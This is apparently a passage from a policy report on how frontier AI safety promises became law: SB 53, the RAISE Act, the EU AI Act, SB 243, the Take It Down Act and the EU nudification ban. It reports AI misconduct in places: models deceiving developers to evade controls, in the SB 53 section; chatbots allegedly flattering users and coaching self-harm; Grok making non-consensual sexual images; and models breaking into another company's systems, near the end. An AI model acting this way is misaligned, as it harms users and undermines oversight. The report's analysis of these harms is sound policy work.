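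The number of people who have to agree probably explains more of the speed than either. The three national laws from Britain and Australia took between under one month and six months, and in each case the government could count on enough votes in parliament. The six statutes in the table that went through Congress took 8 to 24 months, and all three failures were also in Congress. Australia also passed new laws on hate crimes and hate groups in January 2026, the month after gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia's New Hate Crime Laws Need Human Rights Monitoring* (2026).

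This weakens the case that deliberate acts lead to faster laws. Of the four quick responses to deliberate acts, two came from parliamentary governments and one from an agency with emergency powers. The fourth, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was the fastest of the six statutes that went through Congress. The dog law was also very fast, although nobody had planned the attacks. Intent may still matter, but one statute is weak evidence that it does.

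Comparisons between responses to the same incident are more reliable. Christchurch led to a criminal law in three weeks and a pledge in two months, while the EU took two years to adopt a regulation it had already drafted. Lac-Mégantic and the toy recalls each led to one requirement that survived largely intact and another that the government repealed or narrowed. The type of incident can't explain these differences, but it could still affect whether a government acts at all, which these comparisons can't test.

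The sample is too small and too selective to show which types of incident lead to lasting law. Thirteen of the 16 incidents (81 percent) led to a binding rule, whereas the lists of chemical accidents suggested a rate of at most about 2 percent. The rates differ because most of the 16 became well known through the laws that followed them, although Equifax, East Palestine and recombinant DNA are included because Congress failed to act. In 13 cases, the law at issue was mainly American. Only one incident involved no actual harm, so the table can't show how governments respond to near misses, which rarely attract historians unless a disaster follows.

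## What frontier AI companies have promised and how much is already law

Frontier AI companies began making safety promises to governments in 2023, and in 2025 California made some of them legally binding, although no AI model had caused a catastrophe. Of the earlier cases, only recombinant DNA also involved a feared harm that had not occurred, and Congress never passed a law on it.

Most of the promises come from three agreements. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In May 2024 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI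 models, which explains how companies can meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

These agreements and the companies' own policies contain six main safety promises.

- Companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The White House commitments covered testing by both employees and outsiders.
- They protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. This promise also dates from 2023.
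- They publish a safety framework, which says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and frameworks became the core of the Seoul commitments.
- They report serious incidents. In 2023 companies promised only to share information about risks. The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.
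- They let outsiders evaluate their models. The EU code generally requires this, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.
- They stop if a model is too dangerous. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that they set themselves.

### How well companies have kept their promises

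In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

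The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent, and Apple, the last company to join, had the lowest, 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. The lowest average for any commitment was 17 percent, for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but its own company scores rule that out.)

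These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company may guard its weights well but have good reason not to publish the details, so its score can be too low. Scores can also be too high. The highest average was 92 percent, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because companies that made no such models got full marks. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

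The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because unlike the studies of Responsible Care, it scored only companies that had signed, and only once. Some of them would probably have tested their models anyway. The White House had set up no system for checking whether companies kept the pledge, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

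Two more recent assessments cited by CSIS are no better. The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. Both groups campaign for stricter AI safety, so their assessments partly reflect their own view of what is adequate.

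Outside evaluators would need more access to do better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a company gives evaluators more access, it usually negotiates a private contract and can influence what they examine, when, and what they publish. The paper proposes four levels of audit. The best current practice reaches only the first, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from mandatory audits, but the paper also calls for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors.

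### When companies rewrite their own frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

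Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For example, a RAND report had found that protecting weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The new version replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. It also adds regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review in some circumstances.

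In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. They have a point, because the company had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and the promise was meant for the situation where safeguards proved difficult. But a company that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantage while its competitors continue, which is the free-rider problem again. The bargaining models would also predict a weaker pledge once the threat of a law had faded, and Anthropic names the political climate as one of its reasons for the change.

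OpenAI also rewrote its 2023 framework in April 2025, keeping only the top two of four risk levels, "High" and "Critical", as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* explains. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified those safeguards. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

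The gap mattered by August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that one of its unreleased models might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework again and adding stronger monitoring in the meantime. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The idea comes from the safety cases that operators must write in industries such as nuclear power. Companies can therefore make their frameworks stricter or looser as they choose.

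### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made some of these promises legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

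Both states cover models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations, but the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold, pose "systemic risk" and need the strictest treatment. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

| Promise | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
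|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Company describes its approach and publishes a summary of results with each new model | Same, but framework must go into detail | Act requires evaluation, including adversarial testing |
| Security of weights | Framework must describe it | Same | Act requires adequate cybersecurity |
| Published framework | Company must write, publish and follow one | Same | Code requires a framework, with a public summary where necessary |
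| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Act requires reports without undue delay; code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but company must disclose how far it used it | Same | Optional under the Act; code usually requires it |
| Pausing | Only if the company's framework promises it | Same | Code bars signatories from proceeding if they judge the risk unacceptable; Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
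| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

It is unclear which companies the state laws cover. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above the states' computing threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But companies rarely publish how much computing they use, and Anthropic has written a framework to comply with these laws even though none of its models were on that list.

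California's SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company must report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. As a result, California officials may never hear about some near misses. The EU code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

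### Following your own rules or meeting the government's

California and New York mainly require companies to publish a framework and follow it, rather than meet a standard set by government. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights, but it doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the security must be.

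Suppose one company promises in its framework to stop training if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, while another promises only that senior managers will meet. If both companies' models reach that point and both companies continue training after a meeting, only the first company has broken the law. The more a company promises, the more it can be punished for, so companies have a reason to promise less.

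A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework that binds a company legally may be separate from its best-known safety policy. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the terms of the laws, with sections on systemic risk and critical safety incidents. So when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, its legal duties did not necessarily change. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance document.

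California has no regulator that judges whether a company's framework is good enough, unlike Britain and Norway with their offshore safety cases. The state's attorney general can sue a company for ignoring its framework, but not for writing an unambitious one that covers the required topics. New York is creating an office to oversee its act. Companies will fund the office, and it will be able to demand more reporting from them.

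New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. The ban would have set a government standard, though a vague one. Governor Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The final act dropped the ban and copied most of California's text. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

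The EU is closer to setting a standard of its own. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk regardless of their frameworks, and the Commission can disagree with a company about whether it has done enough. But the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, and the code lets each signatory set its own criteria. The EU's larger fines may matter more. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

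### Why these laws didn't need a catastrophe

One reason is that the companies had already written much of the text. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers were reporting enough. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)) repeats that finding almost word for word. Anthropic had also published a proposal for legislators to use in writing a transparency law.

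A failed bill prompted the California law. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. But he also asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The failed bill thus had some of the effect that an accident had in other industries, because it made legislation a serious possibility and left Newsom needing an alternative.

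*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that lawmakers should use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. It summarised its approach as "trust but verify" and favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. The report didn't endorse a bill, but SB 53 cites it in its findings. SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047.

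SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. According to a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final act made outside evaluation optional and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislators also removed an audit requirement from their bill (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

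Without those requirements, the laws cost the leading companies relatively little, since they already published frameworks and tested their models. Anthropic supported SB 53, though several technology and business associations opposed it or wanted changes, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Like the owners of stronger tank cars, the leading companies also had a reason to want competitors to bear the same costs. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and the ones closest to industry practice became law. It calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". The presidential commission made much the same complaint about API's offshore standards. Illinois is a partial exception, because its legislature passed a bill in 2026 requiring outside audits.

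Events outside California helped. The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, and when ChatGPT made powerful general-purpose models famous in late 2022, negotiators added duties covering these models. In the United States, Congress considered a ten-year block on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 passed two months later. Many of the same researchers, campaigners and companies took part in the European and American debates, and CSIS thinks this explains the similar results better than one government copying another.

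New evidence had weakened the case for a recombinant DNA law, but AI models kept becoming more capable while legislators debated. The NIH could also withhold funding, whereas the White House commitments included no penalty.

### Voluntary standards in negligence law

A voluntary standard can matter in court even without a statute. Under negligence law, someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care may have to pay for it, and American courts often look at an industry's customs and standards to decide what reasonable care is. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force. For example, the victims of an AI accident could argue that the developer fell short of the risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

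A company can't always defend itself by showing that it did what everyone else did. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat had breached its duty of care because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one either. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo that the tug lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this reasoning as a formula, in which a precaution is required if

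cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the harm.

If better security for model weights would cost $5 million and prevent a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, a company that skipped it would have trouble defending itself, because the expected loss of $10 million is more than the security would have cost. Showing that its competitors' security was equally poor wouldn't help much.

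The argument has limits. A negligence case requires that someone has already been harmed and can show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. Causation could be difficult to prove if a criminal used the model or another company had modified it. A catastrophe might also cost more than the developer could pay. Courts usually treat a company's own policy as evidence of what is reasonable, not as a binding standard, and the threat of lawsuits may encourage companies to write vague policies. Kierans and colleagues think the opposite incentive is stronger, because good records help a careful developer defend itself.

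The new state laws leave this route open. New York's act doesn't let victims sue over a violation of the act itself, but neither state's law removes remedies people already had. A developer that ignores its own published framework could therefore owe far more in damages than in state penalties if its model causes serious harm.

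## AI harms to identifiable people, and the laws that followed

Families of people who died by suicide have brought negligence claims against AI companies. Their cases and the spread of fake sexual images of real people led to binding laws. These laws followed harm to people whose names and ages legislators knew, whereas California's SB 53 addresses catastrophes that haven't happened.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

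Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had responded badly when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge wasn't prepared to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the lawsuit proceed. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no court decided whether it had been negligent.

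Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides* (2025). Three of those four people were adults. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so OpenAI can dispute how much ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths.

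Both companies announced safeguards as soon as the first families sued. On the day of Garcia's suit, Character.AI described a new reminder after an hour of use and new pop-ups directing users to a suicide prevention line. It introduced a separate model for under-18s that December. OpenAI admitted on the day of the Raines' suit that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents if its systems detected a teenager in acute distress.

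The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The day before, senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The company had probably made its decision earlier, with several lawsuits pending, but the timing fits the bargaining models.

### What SB 243 requires

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, on 30 January 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 243* (2025), three months after Garcia sued. The Raines did not sue until two weeks before the final votes, which LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records as 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, 20 months after Setzer's death, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York had passed a law with similar provisions earlier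 in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because people use it for company as well as for work, though OpenAI could argue otherwise.

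| SB 243 duty | What the families alleged or reporters found | What companies already did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably think it human, and always tell known minors | Setzer reportedly knew he wasn't talking to a person | Character.AI already displayed a disclaimer |
| Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Raine received referrals, but his parents say harmful conversations continued | Both companies made referrals |
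| Remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Both teenagers used chatbots heavily for months | Character.AI announced a reminder after one hour, and OpenAI added reminders in August 2025 |
| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to have sex | Setzer's mother alleged sexual role-play in text | Character.AI introduced a separate model for minors |

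Most of these duties require no more than the two companies were already doing, or had promised to do, when the law passed. They still bind competitors that had done less and prevent any company from dropping the safeguards later. But a three-hour reminder is weaker than a one-hour reminder, and the rule on sexual content doesn't clearly cover the written role-play that Garcia complained about.

The suicide protocol is the most important duty, and unlike the break reminders and the rule on sexual content, it also protects adults. A company may not let a chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing harmful content, but the law doesn't require the protocol to succeed. If a protocol works for the first hundred messages and then fails, as OpenAI admitted could happen, a family could argue that it doesn't satisfy the law, and the company could reply that it had a protocol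 and published it. A court will have to decide how good a protocol must be.

The protections for minors apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. A 14-year-old who enters a false date of birth may therefore get none of them, and a company that tries to estimate its users' ages takes on more duties than one that doesn't ask. California partly closed this gap with another law signed the same day. From 2027, operating systems must send apps the user's age range, and an app developer that receives this information is legally presumed to know the user's age range.

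Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. The figures will be hard to interpret alone, because a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing. The number of referrals could be large, since OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

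The legislature removed the provision that came closest to the families' main complaint. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. The final act has no such requirement. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

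### More states, and a stalemate in Congress

Other states soon took up the subject. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) attributes the wave of state regulation to high-profile incidents. It also reports that the Trump administration, which opposes much state AI regulation, asked Congress not to override state laws protecting children from harmful chatbots.

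Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, worries that companies will face conflicting state rules, and that many of the bills copy age checks and bans that haven't worked for social media. The first concern is weaker where states require much the same things, as New York and California do. But legislators have little evidence on which safeguards reduce harm, because both the products and the safeguards are new.

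Before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, launched the GUARD Act alongside bereaved parents. The bill would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, from Senator Hawley's office, says it would also make companies criminally accountable if their products push minors towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for it.

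The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that age checks would create stores of identity documents that hackers could steal, and could link every conversation to a named person. That is a serious drawback for people who ask a chatbot about things they would tell nobody else, including suicidal thoughts. Under SB 243, companies instead act only on what they already know, which protects privacy but misses children who lie about their age.

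The House chose a milder approach. On 29 June it passed the KIDS Act, a package that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and not licensed professionals, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The vote was 267 to 117, but *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the package lacks a general obligation to prevent harm to children, known as a duty of care, which senators consider essential. In August a Senate committee advanced four other bills, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

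### The attorneys general

State attorneys general could act without a new statute because every state already bans deceptive business practices. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to technology companies asking them to better protect children from chatbots and social media, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, and a coalition of 42 states demanded records on how ChatGPT treats minors and on its "sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

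On 14 October 2026 eight more states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), whereas SB 243's sponsors were all Democrats. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and coach people to hurt themselves or others. They also say OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. If they are right, OpenAI's statements about safety have exposed it to legal liability even though no legislature made them binding.

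OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The watchdog Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

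The suits could address design features that SB 243 does not regulate. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so Meta promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI is also asking for industry-wide rules, which would impose the same costs on its competitors.

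### The Take It Down Act

The first federal law on AI-generated sexual images also came from a case involving teenagers. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her and other girls into fake nudes, and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get the images removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat.

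An American child-protection charity had already been running a service called Take It Down since February 2023 that let young people send digital fingerprints of sexual images of themselves to platforms that took part voluntarily. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with the same name in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House didn't act before the session ended. They reintroduced it in January 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the incident.

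The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for requests. Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking, much as Albus warned about the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content. The act has no penalty for false requests, which makes such deletions more likely.

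Under the act, a victim can get an image removed, and prosecutors can charge the person who posted it. The act doesn't regulate the apps that make the images, so a company that sells one has no duty under the act to stop producing more images.

### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The policies of xAI, Grok's developer, already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the main problem was that xAI had not kept its existing commitment. The company first limited the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it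 would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

The US Senate responded within days, passing the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January. The bill would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share fake sexual images of them. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, after images of this kind depicting the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, but the House never voted on it. Steptoe's tracker showed no further progress on the new version by August 2026.

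On 19 November 2025, weeks before the scandal, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill intended to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The proposal contained no ban on "nudification" tools, but members of the European Parliament added one in an effort led by the Irish member Michael McNamara, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the global outrage over Grok.

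| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Grok scandal | Early January 2026 | – |
| Parliament proposes adding the ban | March 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Parliament and member states agree | 7 May 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Parliament gives final approval | June 2026 | About 1 month |
| Amended law signed | 8 July 2026 | About 1 month |
| Law in force | 27 July 2026 | 19 days |
| Ban applies | 2 December 2026 | About 4 months |

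The EU went from scandal to law in less than seven months, compared with 25 months for its terrorist content rules after Christchurch. The omnibus bill that contained the ban on nudification tools was urgent for a reason unrelated to Grok. It also gave companies up to 16 more months to comply with the AI Act's first major duties for high-risk systems, and it entered into force just before those duties were due to apply (ComplexDiscovery, *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, 2026). Legislators who wanted the delay had to pass the bill by August, and the ban passed with it. A ban in a separate bill would probably have taken much longer.

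The AI Act's ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum for general-purpose models is 3 percent.

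Unlike the Take It Down Act, the EU's ban on "nudification" apps applies to the company that supplies the tool. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), this includes a company that sells a system without reasonable measures to prevent such images, even if it didn't design the system to make them. The supplier of a general chatbot like Grok could therefore break the law. But many Grok users asked for pictures of women in bikinis, which may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so it is unclear whether the ban covers them. The Commission's draft guidelines might settle some of these questions. The Commission is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

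### Why the narrow versions passed

Many of the victims were children, and almost nobody wanted to defend what had happened to them, which helps explain votes like 409 to 2. But Setzer's and Raine's deaths were as relevant to AB 1064, which failed, as to SB 243, and as relevant to the engagement rule California dropped as to the break reminders it kept. The main difference was how much each measure required of companies. Showing a reminder or handling a removal request adds a step to a product, while a limit on emotional manipulation could change how a company trains its models and makes money.

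A narrow remedy doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. The DEFIANCE Act would require almost nothing of technology companies and has still not passed the House. The successful bills also had a clear route to passage, whether through a sympathetic legislature in California or a European bill with a deadline.

The laws on sexual images address the cause of harm more directly than the laws on chatbots. The cause of the images is fairly simple, because they come from tools that can generate them, and the EU ban applies to those tools. But a ban on suppliers has little practical effect when people run openly available models on their own computers. In the chatbot cases, the families and the states blame products that agree with users, encourage long conversations and become less reliable as those conversations continue. SB 243 requires companies to plan for a crisis but doesn't limit those features,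 and its extra protections for minors don't cover the adults who were among those who died.

It is too early to judge whether any of these laws will last. SB 243 is less than a year old, and its first reports aren't due until after July 2027. The American removal duty has applied for about six months and the European ban for three days. Companies have already built most of the safeguards that SB 243 requires, so they have less reason to fight it than to fight age checks, which would be a recurring cost.

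## Dangerous capabilities and escaped AI agents: orders, pledges and bills

The laws on chatbots and fake images followed harm to particular people. In 2026 the American government also faced an AI model whose capabilities alarmed officials, and then models that broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The response included an executive order, an emergency use of export controls, a non-binding accord and several bills, none of which Congress had passed by early December.

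### Mythos and the voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The announcement changed the politics of AI even though the model had not harmed anyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift", most visible among Trump administration officials. They had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

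The shift was uneven. On 28 May the White House called off an executive order on federal reviews of AI models a few hours before President Trump was due to sign it, according to TensorFeed. The investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called to object. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version that let developers submit frontier models before release for a federal review of up to 30 days, focused on cybersecurity and national security. The abandoned version had allowed 90 days and put more pressure on companies to take part.

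The June order created a voluntary arrangement and, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, disclaimed any licensing requirement. The arrangement had the usual free-rider problem, because a company that submitted a model could lose up to a month to competitors that didn't.

### Export controls on two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a newer model, Fable. The Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had apparently tested Fable before its release, according to *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Anthropic was "not told not to deploy" it.

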